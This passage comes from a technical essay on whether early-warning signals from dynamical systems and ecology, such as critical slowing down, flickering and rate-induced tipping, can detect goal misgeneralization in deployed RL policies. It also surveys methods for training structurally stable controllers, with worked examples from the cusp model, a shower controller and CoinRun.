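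*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) derives the corresponding result for a system that moves in steps. If each step multiplies the distance by m and adds noise of standard deviation σ, the variance is σ²/(1 − m²) and the autocorrelation from one step to the next is m. For the shower controller, m = 1 − 0.5μ, so the autocorrelation falls from 0.5 at μ = 1 to −0.9 at μ = 3.8, just before the comfortable temperature loses its stability. A monitor that looks for rising autocorrelation would therefore give no warning of the bifurcation. The variance first falls from 1.33σ² at μ = 1 to σ² at μ = 2, then rises to 5.3σ² at μ = 3.8.

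### Flickering between goals

Strong enough noise can carry an agent back and forth between two attractors, which is called flickering. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation, gives the average wait before the agent leaves an attractor:

τ = 2π / √(λ_a λ_b) · e^(2ΔU/σ²)

Here λ_a is the recovery rate at the attractor and λ_b is the rate at which the state moves away from the basin boundary. If we picture the state as a ball in a landscape with two valleys, ΔU is the height of the ridge above the valley the ball is in.

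In the cusp model with σ = 0.5, an agent at h = 0 spends about 33 units of time near one goal before switching to the other. At h = −0.20, it spends roughly 11 units near the proxy and 200 near the intended goal before switching. This flickering shows that both attractors exist, and the time spent near each shows which is more stable, but flickering can occur even when no fold is close.

With weaker noise, the agent may switch once and not switch back. At σ = 0.1, it stays near the proxy for an average of tens of millions of time units at h = −0.20, about 1,300 at h = −0.30 and about 50 at h = −0.35. If h falls slowly, the agent will almost certainly have left before h reaches −0.38, so nobody will observe the large variance in the last row of the table. Scheffer and colleagues warn that, in general, disturbances often trigger a transition well before the bifurcation, so a trend in the indicators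 can't be used to predict when the transition will happen.

### Past climates and a lake

Controlled experiments with lasers and neurons have confirmed that critical slowing down happens at bifurcations. It is less clear whether anyone can detect it in a system they don't control. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, looked for it in geological records of eight abrupt climate shifts, including the ends of four glaciations and the change of North Africa from savanna to desert. They used only data from before each shift, removed slow trends, and calculated the autocorrelation in a moving window.

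The autocorrelation rose before all eight shifts. Dakos and colleagues measured how steadily it rose with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a quantity always rises, −1 if it always falls and near 0 if it has no trend. The values of τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.83. They compared these trends with those in random series with similar properties and found that about half could well have arisen by chance. The three strongest trends, in the records with the most data points, were unlikely to be chance, and the combined p-value for all eight was 0.003.

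Later work supported some of these results and undermined others. In *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down*, Lenton, Livina and colleagues (2012) varied the window length and the method of removing trends, and still found slowing down before the warming at the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period near the end of the last ice age. But *Climate bifurcation during the last deglaciation* (Lenton and colleagues, 2012) reports that Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined a more detailed Greenland ice core and found no early warning signs before any of the abrupt warmings during that ice age, which they attributed to noise.

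*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes a cleaner test, in which researchers gradually added largemouth bass, a predator, to a lake dominated by small fish. The lake started with 39 adult bass, and the researchers added 42 more in 2008 and 2009. The bass produced well over a thousand young in 2009. By August 2010, the lake's food web resembled that of a nearby lake, left alone for comparison, where bass already dominated.

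Carpenter and colleagues looked for warnings in the concentration of chlorophyll, a measure of how much algae the water contains. In the summer of 2009, its variance rose far above that in the other lake, and its estimated recovery rate fell close to zero. The transition was already under way by then, but it took more than another year to complete. They acknowledge that they had created ideal conditions: a slow change, frequent measurements and an undisturbed lake for comparison. They also didn't identify the mechanism of the transition, so the experiment is better evidence for the warning signs than for any particular bifurcation.

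### False alarms and missing alarms

A successful prediction means little unless we know how often the same method raises false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, measured the false alarm rate for three datasets: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and one of the glaciations that Dakos and colleagues had studied. They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a saddle-node bifurcation. They simulated 500 series from each model and tested how well the trend in variance distinguished the stable series from those approaching a bifurcation. They also tested a more demanding method, which fits both models to a series and compares how probable the series is under each.

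| Data | Observations | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: model comparison | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

Variance did little better than chance on the water flea and glaciation data. Model comparison did much better on the glaciation data, but the test favoured it because the series came from the same two models that it fits, and real systems may follow neither model.

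False alarms matter more when bifurcations are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 deployments of a policy approach a fold, and variance predicts folds as well as it did in the simulated population. An operator who wants to detect 90% of the folds will get about 4 or 5 correct alarms and 47 false ones.

Historical examples can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in an unchanging environment, where nothing was approaching a bifurcation. By chance, 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed, and many of those 266 showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A population that collapses by chance has to make an unusually long run of moves in one direction, which raises both statistics.

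The same bias would affect anyone who collected cases of policies changing their goals and searched the logs for warning signs. To avoid it, Boettiger and Hastings recommend repeating the experiment and analysing every run, including those in which nothing happened. Ecologists can seldom do this, but it is easy with a frozen policy in a simulator.

The run of moves itself fails as a warning because the same pattern appears before any unusually large deviation. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) found it even in a system with only one stable state, where no transition was possible. The pattern also leaves little time to act. The average wait for a deviation of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), but the duration of the final excursion grows only as log(L/σ).

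Not all bifurcations cause slowing down either. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several that don't, including sudden changes in chaotic attractors. In one model of a food chain, the top predator dies out with no earlier change in any population's variance. In another model, the variance falls as the collapse approaches. Some trained walking policies are chaotic too, so they might lose an attractor this way.

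A system can also recover more slowly from disturbances without any bifurcation, at the point where its smooth response to a changing environment is steepest. Recovery slows before many gradual bifurcations too, since the recovery rate also falls to zero at pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations. Slower recovery indicates sensitivity, but not whether the coming change will be abrupt or reversible, or which goal the agent will pursue afterwards.

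### Tipping by bifurcation, by noise and by speed

The missing warnings in Greenland and in the simulated populations fit a classification in *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011). In bifurcation-induced tipping, a parameter crosses a critical value and the attractor loses its stability or vanishes. In noise-induced tipping, a random disturbance pushes the state into another basin of attraction. In rate-induced tipping, the parameter changes too fast for the state to follow the moving attractor.

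Rate-induced tipping can happen even if the system is perfectly stable at every fixed value of the parameter. Consider a version of the saddle-node equation in which the environment has a reference point c:

dx/dt = 1 − (x − c)²

At any fixed c, the state settles at c + 1 with a recovery rate of 2, and the basin boundary is at c − 1. Now let c move upward at a steady speed v. The distance y = x − c follows

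dy/dt = (1 − v) − y²

If v is below 1, the state follows c at a distance of √(1 − v), but if v is above 1, y has no resting point and the state falls further behind. The critical speed is 1, although c has no critical value. Similarly, a robot arm that can reach an object anywhere on a table might lose track of the object if someone slides it too fast.

Ashwin and colleagues produced each kind of tipping separately in one simple model of a planet's temperature. Slowly reducing the incoming sunlight caused tipping by bifurcation, and random disturbances caused tipping by noise. Changing how the planet's reflectivity depends on temperature caused tipping only when the change was fast enough. The temperature recovered at a rate of 0.18 per year but ran away at 0.19.

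*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) gives a more natural example. In its model, herbivores thrive if plant growth speeds up gradually but die out if the same change happens too quickly. The herbivores eat less once the vegetation is overgrown, so it stays overgrown. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek attribute this to basin instability, which means that the old resting state lies outside the new one's basin of attraction, so a fast enough change leaves the system in the wrong basin. Reversing the change sometimes fails to prevent the collapse and sometimes causes it.

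Basin instability is easy to test for. An experimenter lets the system settle in the old environment, switches abruptly to the new one, and sees where the system goes. In the cusp model, changing h alone can't cause basin instability while both attractors exist, because the proxy attractor is always above 0.58 and the basin boundary is always below that value. Real policies might have it, especially if they store information about their behaviour before the environment changed.

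| Kind of tipping | Does slowing down give a warning? | A useful test |
|---|---|---|
| By bifurcation | Often, if the parameter approaches its critical value gradually | Measure recovery at several fixed parameter values |
| By noise | No | Find the smallest push that changes the outcome |
| By speed | Not at fixed parameter values; sometimes while the parameter is moving | Change the parameter at several speeds, including all at once |

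The qualification in the last row comes from cases like the moving reference point. In the equation for y, the recovery rate is 2√(1 − v), which falls from 2 when c is stationary (v = 0) to 0.63 when v = 0.9. Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work in such cases, because steady motion turns the problem into an ordinary bifurcation with v as its parameter, but they don't expect them to work for irregular changes.

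### Why deployed policies may give no warning

Many distribution shifts happen all at once. The shower controller goes directly from a training house to one where μ = 5. It is unstable from its first minutes there, so there is no approach to the bifurcation to observe. Other shifts are gradual, such as the mechanical wear that Trinh and colleagues mention. A robot whose joints loosen over months might recover more slowly from each bump before it fails.

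The best-known cases of goal misgeneralization also involve no bifurcation to warn of. The CoinRun agent rests at the right-hand wall wherever the coin is. If someone moves the agent back a few squares, it takes about the same number of steps to return whether the coin is beside the wall or far from it. A monitor of recovery rates would correctly show that the agent is stable. Similarly, the tipping index for language models describes a moving state that reaches a fixed boundary, so the text can change without any attractor losing stability.

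Noise may also be missing. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic and nothing disturbs the agent, σ is zero and so is the variance, however small λ becomes. A policy that samples its actions adds noise, but the amount depends on how evenly it spreads probability over them. A change of environment may alter both this amount and λ, so either could make the variance rise or fall.

Short episodes make the signal weaker. If every episode starts at the attractor, the variance after time t is

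V(t) = (σ²/2λ)(1 − e^(−2λt))

At h = −0.38 in the cusp model, the variance reaches only 0.83σ² after one unit of time, a third of its final value, because fluctuations build up slowly in a system that recovers slowly. A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can also lose an attractor without any change in its recovery rate.

### Pushing the agent on purpose

Most of these difficulties come from relying on natural disturbances. An experimenter with a copy of the policy and a simulator can instead nudge the agent at several values of μ and time its recovery, as in the test proposed earlier for robot arms. The experimenter can also make the shift in small steps, even if it will happen suddenly in deployment. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the nudges can be small enough to carry no risk of triggering a transition, so the test might even be safe on a real robot.

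An experimenter can also extrapolate the measurements to predict where the bifurcation is, but the correct method depends on the type of bifurcation. Near a saddle-node, the recovery rate λ is proportional to the square root of the distance to the critical value, so λ² falls roughly linearly. In the cusp model, λ is 1.32 at h = −0.20 and 0.86 at h = −0.30. A straight line through the λ² values reaches zero at h = −0.37, slightly before the true fold at −0.385. A line through the λ values reaches zero at −0.49, so an experimenter who relied on it would expect the agent to be safe well after it had switched. Near a pitchfork, λ itself falls linearly. If the type of bifurcation is unknown, taking more measurements is safer than extrapolating far.

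A perturbation has to push the system in the right direction to reveal a warning sign. Boettiger and colleagues describe a predator-prey model by Boerlijst and others in which warning signs appeared only when the noise affected young prey, and only in the numbers of young prey. A policy has the same problem on a larger scale. Nudging a robot's arm tests how the policy holds the arm's position, but if the policy's choice of goal depends on a slow variable in its memory, the nudge may barely affect that variable. An experimenter should therefore also perturb the policy's memory and observations, and look for the slowest recovery.

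The size of the push matters too. In the cusp model, the basin boundary is 0.45 away from the proxy attractor at h = −0.30 but only 0.11 away at h = −0.38. A push of 0.2 towards the boundary would therefore measure recovery at h = −0.30 but cause a switch at h = −0.38. In a simulator, causing a switch is useful because the smallest push that does so shows how vulnerable the agent is to tipping by noise.

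Pushing the agent works only for shifts that someone thought to test. Varying friction doesn't show how the agent will respond to an unfamiliar colour. Pushing also can't show whether the agent is pursuing the right goal, since it can return to the proxy as fast as it would to the intended goal. To tell which goal it is pursuing, the experimenter has to check where it ends up.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and asking for help

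Another approach is to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, whether or not it affects the agent's stability, and let someone else take over. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this for cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, so retraining can't correct the goal.

This was the purpose of the CoinRun experiment in which Trinh and colleagues let an unsure agent call on an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. The first agent asked for help whenever its uncertainty was high compared with the values recorded in training. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities or scores the policy gave to its actions.

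All five uncertainty measures improved the agent's results, even when it rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But most of the requests came too late, at the right-hand wall. To get earlier requests, Trinh and colleagues used Deep SVDD, which learns what normal inputs look like and scores unusual ones higher. It was clearly better than the uncertainty measures when applied to the agent's internal features, but hardly better when applied to the screen, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

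An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly outperformed the five uncertainty measures and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests come earlier in the level, when the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. Even the better version of Deep SVDD showed no connection between its requests and the coin's appearance, so its advantage probably had little to do with noticing that the coin had moved.

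Much better timing is possible. Trinh and colleagues trained two programs to decide when the agent should get help, and with either one, the agent and the expert together did better than the expert alone had done in its training environment. But those programs learned from the test levels, and a designer who could train on the test levels could just retrain the agent. *YRC-Bench* (2025) formalises the more realistic problem of choosing a rule for requesting help without access to the test tasks, when each request is penalised. Trinh and colleagues did not penalise requests, but compared methods at equal rates of asking.

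Warning signals have similar difficulties with robot arms. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests monitors that use OpenVLA's internal activity while something blocks part of the camera's view. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One monitor scored between 0.59 and 0.67, depending on which network layer it used. When each warning made the robot pause, the monitor raised six or seven warnings per episode. Unlike early warning signals in ecology, these monitors check for unusual activity rather than measure recovery.

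Unfamiliar inputs and instability can occur separately. New wallpaper may trigger an input monitor without affecting where the agent goes. A change in friction may not show in any camera image until the robot begins to sway. Input monitors and push tests would therefore detect different failures, and neither would have detected the CoinRun agent's failure in time.

Brown and Young predict before deployment what an agent will do in a new environment, based on how it was trained, so their approach needs no monitoring. It can identify a proxy goal even if that goal is perfectly stable. However, it requires data on many agents trained in related ways, which is feasible to collect for small mazes but expensive for large models.

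### Learned predictors of tipping

An approaching bifurcation and a change in noise can look the same in simple statistics such as variance, so researchers have trained neural networks to distinguish them. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained one on 4,000 simulated series to recognise flickering, then tested it on six equations it had not seen. In half of the test runs, a parameter moved towards a tipping point, while in the other half it stayed fixed and the noise grew and then shrank.

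The variance rose in both halves, and its AUROC was close to 0.5 for most of the equations. The network did much better on all six equations. One of them is the cusp model with r = 0.5, so the test is relevant to an agent choosing between two goals. But on real data, the network missed the flickering in two of four records of dormouse body temperature before hibernation. It also needs long series. Its training examples had 5,000 to 10,000 steps, while the agent that collected shields trained in episodes of 25 steps.

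Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, built a more general predictor called TipPFN, which works with at most 128 observations. They trained it on millions of simulated examples to estimate how far a system is from its critical value, as a fraction of the distance at the start. It can also take context, meaning up to three complete runs of the same system in which the distance is known. These are the average AUROC scores for recognising an approaching transition:

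| Systems | Variance | TipPFN, no context | TipPFN, two runs as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated folds | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Ocean circulation model, tipping by speed | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Real water-flea populations | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Brain recordings before seizures | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| All 15 sets of data | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The result for tipping by speed is surprising because TipPFN was trained only on bifurcations. Without context, its score was far worse than chance, so it was systematically ranking the dangerous runs as safer, but adding context corrected this. Part of TipPFN's advantage in the simulations comes from extra variables that the older methods didn't receive, which carry information about the changing parameter. None of the methods worked for the seizures.

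Neither study tested a trained policy, but a policy's own runs could provide the context that TipPFN needs. Before deployment, an experimenter could sweep μ in a simulator until the agent changes its goal, record several such runs, and give them to TipPFN. The runs would have to come from the policy that will be deployed. TipPFN's predictions got worse when Sevinchan and colleagues took the context from a different random version of the same kind of system, and policies that differ only in their random seed can pursue different goals.

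## Whether structurally stable policies can be trained

A warning helps only if someone can act on it in time. The alternative is to train a policy whose closed loop has no bifurcation near the conditions it will meet. Control engineers have several methods that partly achieve this, most of which come with proofs. It is less clear that these methods help with goal misgeneralization, because a policy can stably pursue the wrong goal.

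### Rough systems

The idea of structural stability dates from 1937, when Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin defined "rough" systems. *Structural stability* (Pugh and Peixoto, 2008) gives their definition for a pair of equations, dx/dt = P(x, y) and dy/dt = Q(x, y), on a disc where every trajectory that meets the edge crosses it inwards. A perturbed system adds a function p to P and a function q to Q. The original system is rough if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever p, q and their first derivatives are all smaller than δ, a continuous and invertible map takes the original trajectories to the perturbed ones and moves every point by less than ε. Solomon Lefschetz later had "rough" translated as "structurally stable", the term still used.

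The condition on derivatives matters for neural networks because a network that copies a good controller to within 0.01 could still have different attractors if its output is jagged. For example, the equation dx/dt = −x has one fixed point. Adding 0.01 sin(1000x) changes the right-hand side by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10, and the new equation has seven fixed points, four of them attractors. Jagged outputs may be one reason some of Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues' accurate networks failed to stabilise their system.

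Andronov and Pontryagin also announced that a system on the disc is structurally stable exactly when it meets two conditions. First, no cycle has a multiplier on the unit circle, and no fixed point has an eigenvalue with zero real part, which is the same condition in continuous time. Second, no trajectory runs from one saddle to another, where a saddle is a fixed point that attracts in one direction and repels in another. Basin boundaries often consist of trajectories that end at saddles, so breaking a connection between saddles can change the basins even if every attractor survives.

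In a loop with one state variable, a fixed point survives small changes if its multiplier m is off the unit circle. Let F be the closed-loop rule, so that F(s) − s is zero at a fixed point. The slope of F(s) − s there is m − 1. If m isn't 1, the graph crosses zero at an angle, and a slight shift or tilt moves the crossing but can't remove it. If m is 1, the graph only touches zero or flattens out there, and a slight shift can remove the fixed point or split it in two. The multiplier also changes gradually, so a fixed point with m = 0.5 stays stable if the change is small enough. At m = −1 the fixed point survives, but an arbitrarily small change can make it unstable, as in the shower at μ = 4. With several variables, the same argument applies to all the multipliers.

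An arbitrarily small change can make any system on a disc structurally stable. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this fails in higher dimensions, where some systems have no structurally stable systems near them. So there may be no small adjustment that makes a policy with many state variables structurally stable. Smale also found structurally stable systems with infinitely many cycles, so a walking robot's closed loop could be both chaotic and structurally stable.

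### Recovery, structure and reward

Structural stability means that a system's qualitative behaviour survives small enough changes to its equations, while the recovery rate measures how quickly the state returns after a push when the equations stay fixed. The two properties are related, but a system can have much of one and little of the other. In the cusp model with r = 1 and h = −0.38, an agent heading for the proxy returns to that behaviour after a small enough push. The system is also structurally stable, because none of its three fixed points has an eigenvalue of zero. Yet lowering h by another 0.005 removes the proxy attractor, because structural stability doesn't guarantee that the system tolerates changes of any particular size.

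Robustness of reward is also different from structural stability. When the coin moves, the CoinRun agent's closed loop keeps the same attractor, but the agent's score collapses. Conversely, a robot may begin to limp slightly because its gait repeats every two strides instead of every one. This change is a bifurcation, but the robot may lose hardly any reward.

### The margin

The margin, which is the distance in parameter space from the present environment to the nearest bifurcation, is a more useful quantity than structural stability itself. If the policy in the shower is π(s) = −Ks, where K is how strongly it reacts, then the multiplier is 1 − Kμ, so the comfortable temperature is an attractor for μ between 0 and 2/K.

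| K | Multiplier at μ = 1 | Steps for an error to shrink to a tenth at μ = 1 | Stable up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 8.0 | μ = 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 | μ = 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | μ = 2.2 |

A gentler controller stays stable with a more powerful boiler but takes longer to correct the temperature. The lower limit is μ = 0 for every K, because no policy can control the water temperature with a valve that does nothing. Training can't move bifurcations like this one, which the environment sets.

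When several parameters can change at once, the bifurcation values form a surface that separates stable conditions from unstable ones. *A method for the optimization of nonlinear systems with delays* (2019) measures the margin as the distance d from the present conditions to the closest point on this surface. The line to that point is perpendicular to the surface, so solving the equations for a fold or a Hopf bifurcation together with those for the perpendicular direction gives d. A designer can then optimize performance subject to a minimum value of d.

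To choose that minimum, the designer rescales each parameter so that its uncertainty runs from −1 to 1. With two uncertain parameters, the possible conditions form a square whose corners are √2 from the centre, so a margin of √2 keeps the whole square free of bifurcations. *Robust optimization of periodically operated nonlinear uncertain processes* (2013) applies this margin to a chemical reaction that can oscillate, for the bifurcations in which a cycle's multiplier passes through −1 or a complex pair of multipliers crosses the unit circle. The constraint lowered the objective's value, but the resulting operation was stable and robust.

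Both papers choose operating points for systems with known equations, not the weights of a trained policy. To extend the method to a neural policy, an engineer would have to adjust thousands of weights and find the closest bifurcation again after each adjustment. This is mathematically possible for a smooth policy in a known environment with a few shift parameters, and this approach would target the margin directly. Existing methods for learned policies mostly target something easier to compute.

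### Penalizing sensitivity

One such quantity is the Lyapunov exponent. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures positive exponents in trained policies and modifies Dreamer V3 to lower them. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. The model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. The modified method makes three sets of predictions, computes their variance at each step, and adds it to the training loss.

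The exponent fell in six of seven tasks and rose in the other. The largest drop was in the standing walker, from 0.169 to 0.065, so a tiny push took about 35 steps instead of 14 to grow tenfold. The exponent became negative in only one task, moving a point mass to a target. Rewards stayed similar in most tasks, though the running cheetah's fell from 738 to 675. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, the modified policies clearly did better than the originals in four of six tasks and about as well in the other two.

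This penalty doesn't guarantee stability, and its effect depends on how well the learned model predicts the growth of differences. It also applies only to the training environments, where a lower exponent doesn't imply a wider margin. In the shower, the exponent at μ = 1 is ln|m|, which is −0.69 for K = 0.5 and −2.3 for K = 0.9. The penalty would favour K = 0.9, which loses stability at μ = 2.2, over K = 0.5, which loses it at μ = 4. An engineer who wants a wide margin would have to apply the penalty across a range of μ.

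### Limiting the policy's slope

Since the policy enters the multiplier through its slope, another approach is to constrain that slope. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, use contraction theory, which studies systems where the distance between any two trajectories shrinks exponentially. For dx/dt = a₁x + a₂u with the policy u = π(x), this requires

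a₁ + a₂π′(x) < 0

where π′ is the policy's slope. With a₁ = −1, the slope must be below 1 if a₂ = 1 and below 0.05 if a₂ = 20. If the controller acts only once every Δt seconds, the sum must also stay above −2/Δt. The two limits correspond to multipliers of 1 and −1, so a policy that stays between them at every μ in some range can't bifurcate there.

These limits differ between environments, while training maximises an average over all of them. A steep policy that gets slightly more reward in most environments can therefore score higher on average even if it is unstable in a few. Song and colleagues found this in a simulated robot that had to press a peg against a surface at a given place with a given force. The surface's stiffness and shape varied between episodes. They trained policies with PPO and tested 8,000 trajectories at intervals during training. Some trajectories ended in oscillation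 or drift. The fraction that did so grew during training but stayed below half a percent, so it would be easy to miss. The fraction stayed at zero when the policies' slopes were limited.

The rare failures predicted how well the policies would handle new conditions. Song and colleagues changed the robot's response times and the surface's shape by up to 50%, and its stiffness by up to 100%. Most trajectories of the unconstrained policy then missed the required accuracy, with force errors of up to about 2.5. The constrained policy stayed accurate in all but 8 of 8,000 trajectories, and the force error in those 8 was about 0.14. Its limits were still based on the original parameters, so the method tolerated a fairly inaccurate model.

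The drift shows that a training episode can be too short to reveal where a loop settles. A policy could hold the peg near the goal for the 8 seconds of an episode and then let it slide towards a resting point elsewhere. To prevent this, Song and colleagues gave the policy an extra input, the error accumulated so far. As long as the peg is off target, this input keeps changing, so the robot can't come to rest. They prove that if the loop is also contracting and the policy responds to the accumulated error in every direction, the only resting point is the goal. The extra input alone improved the average return from about −1,000 to −100.

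Quartz, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, train stable policies without knowing the environment's equations in advance. While the agent trains, their method records what happens near the desired resting point and fits a linear model to it. A standard formula then gives the best linear controller for that model. The method penalises any difference between this controller's slope and the neural policy's slope at the resting point. After training, it subtracts a constant from the policy so that the action at the resting point is exactly zero. They then used an automated solver to verify that the resulting policies were stable. The method avoids the oscillation close to the target that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce, but it assumes that the designer knows where the resting point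 should be.

### Policies that are stable for any weights

A constraint on slopes can fail if training violates it somewhere. *Structured Policy Representation* (Urain, Tateo and colleagues, 2020) instead builds policies that are stable whatever their weights are. It starts from a simple system, such as dz/dt = −z, in which everything moves to zero. An invertible neural network f then warps the system's trajectories, like lines drawn on a rubber sheet that is then stretched. The robot follows the warped trajectories y = f(z, c), where c is the context, such as the positions of the target and obstacles. Each warped trajectory corresponds to one in the simple system, so they all converge on the single point f(0, c).

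The proof uses the warp f to convert a Lyapunov function U for the simple system into one for the warped system. If U(z) decreases over time in the simple system, then V(y) = U(f⁻¹(y)) decreases in the warped one. The warp plays the same role as the map in Andronov and Pontryagin's definition. For any weights and any fixed context, the robot's motion is equivalent to that of the same simple system, so no bifurcation can occur within this family of policies.

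The guarantee assumes a known model of the robot, which the policy relies on to produce the accelerations it commands, so a worn joint or a heavy load could break the equivalence. It also assumes that the context eventually stops changing, because the robot cannot converge on a target that keeps moving. Urain and colleagues tested the method on a real arm that learned to pour from 220 demonstrations, in which a person guided the arm by hand. The context was the pot's position and orientation. When someone pushed the arm off course, the policy generated new commands to continue the task.

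Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses*, cover a much larger family of controllers. They start with a system that is already stable, or that a simple base controller has stabilised. Their learned controller contains a model G of this system and works in three steps:

1. It uses G to predict the system's output from its own past actions.
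2. It subtracts the prediction from the measured output, which leaves ω, the part that its actions don't explain.
3. It feeds ω into a component Q, which may be a neural network, and Q determines the next action.

If the model is exact, ω contains only outside disturbances. The controller's actions don't affect ω, so their effects can't feed back through it and grow. The closed loop is therefore stable as long as Q is, where stable means that disturbances with a finite total size cause a response with a finite total size. For systems that are stable to begin with, Galimberti and colleagues also prove the converse, that every stabilizing controller can be written in this form. Training can then search freely over stable choices of Q, and the closed loop is stable even if training ends early.

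A distribution shift changes the real system but not the model inside the controller. Let γ_Δ be the gain of the mismatch, which bounds how large the prediction error can be relative to the actions. The loop remains stable if the gain of Q is below 1/γ_Δ. Suppose the system has a gain of 2 and a shift makes it respond 1 + δ times as strongly, so the mismatch has a gain of 2δ. If Q has a gain of 1, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable for any δ below 0.5. Halving Q's gain raises that limit to 1. These limits are guaranteed minimums, and as in the shower example, a gentler controller has a larger guaranteed margin. In practice γ_Δ is usually unknown, so Galimberti and colleagues suggest lowering the gain of Q until the loop is stable.

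### Changing the policy during deployment

A frozen policy can't adapt when its environment or its task changes. But replacing one stable controller with another can cause instability. Suppose each controller lets a disturbance double before it dies away. If the operator switches at every peak, the disturbance keeps doubling, and after ten switches it is about a thousand times as large.

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, derive a condition that prevents this. Let F be the gain of the system and M the gain of the new controller. At update number i, the operator may switch only if the state is no further than ε from its target, where

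F(M + 1)ε ≤ r_i

The numbers r_i form a budget for all future updates, and they must shrink fast enough that their total is finite. For example, with F = 2, M = 4 and r_i = 1, the state must be within 0.1 of the target. An operator can either attempt updates on a schedule and limit M to what the current state allows, or fix M and wait until the state is close enough to the target.

Saccani and colleagues tested the scheduled version on two simulated robots that had to pass through a narrow gap without colliding. The updates lowered the average cost by 35.1% compared with a controller trained once in advance, and by 40.3% when the robots received sudden knocks. The condition assumes an accurate model of the system. They leave it to future work to add margins for model error and to use the condition during reinforcement learning.

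A method like this might let designers correct a deployed policy without stopping the system, but only after they discover that the policy pursues the wrong goal.

### A wider margin protects the proxy too

In the cusp model, raising r represents training that increases stability without regard to the goal. Raising r from 1 to 2 moves the folds from h = ±0.385 to ±1.09. At h = 0, this almost triples the margin and doubles the recovery rate from 2 to 4. Because the model is symmetric, an agent that heads for the proxy gains just as much stability.

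If the environment shifts to h = −0.5, which strengthens the pull toward the intended goal, the proxy attractor disappears at r = 1 and the agent switches to the intended goal. At r = 2, an agent that starts near the proxy stays there, at x = 1.27, and returns after small pushes at a rate of 2.8. Noise is also less likely to move the agent away from the proxy at r = 2. With σ = 0.5 and h = 0, Kramers' formula gives an average escape time of 33 time units at r = 1 and about 6,600 at r = 2.

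An even simpler example is the earlier agent whose pulls towards the coin at c and the end of the level at L are proportional to distance, with strengths a and b. Its recovery rate is a + b. An agent with a = 1 and b = 0 goes to the coin, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 goes to the end of the level. Both recover at a rate of 1, and neither has a bifurcation at any position of the coin. In training, where c = L, they follow identical trajectories and earn identical rewards. A penalty on the recovery rate or the Lyapunov exponent is the same for both, so it can't be used to select one over the other.

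Some penalties might even favour the proxy. The resting point of this agent moves by a/(a + b) for each unit that the coin moves. A designer who wants a stable policy might penalise all sensitivity to observations, including this one. Training could then eliminate the sensitivity to the coin by lowering a to zero and raising b to compensate, which produces an agent that ignores the coin. The agent would lose no reward in training, where the end of the level is always the right place to go. No experiment seems to have tested whether stability penalties have this effect, but it would be easy to check in the maze with the cheese.

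The proofs don't contradict any of this, because they make no claim about whether the goal is right. Galimberti and colleagues present it as an advantage that designers can choose the cost freely without affecting stability. The same freedom covers a cost that leads to the wrong goal. In each method, something other than the stability condition determines where the loop settles:

| Method | What determines where the loop settles |
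|---|---|
| Penalty on the Lyapunov exponent | Training on the reward |
| Limit on slopes, with accumulated error | An input that measures the distance from the goal |
| Slope matched to a linear controller | A resting point that the designer chooses |
| Warped stable system | A learned function of the context |
| All stabilizing controllers | In the robot tests, a base controller that pulls towards the target |
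| Updates during deployment | In the tests, a base controller that pulls towards the target or along a set path |

The warped system's attractor is f(0, c), where f is learned. If the context c includes both the coin and the end of the level, and the two coincide in every demonstration, training may make f follow either one. If f follows the end of the level, the policy is mathematically guaranteed to reach the wrong place from every starting point when the coin is elsewhere.

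### Following the goal and ignoring the rest

A defender of these methods could reply that this is the wrong kind of stability to require. A policy's behaviour should stay the same under changes that don't matter, such as new wallpaper or a slightly heavier arm, but should follow the goal when the goal moves.

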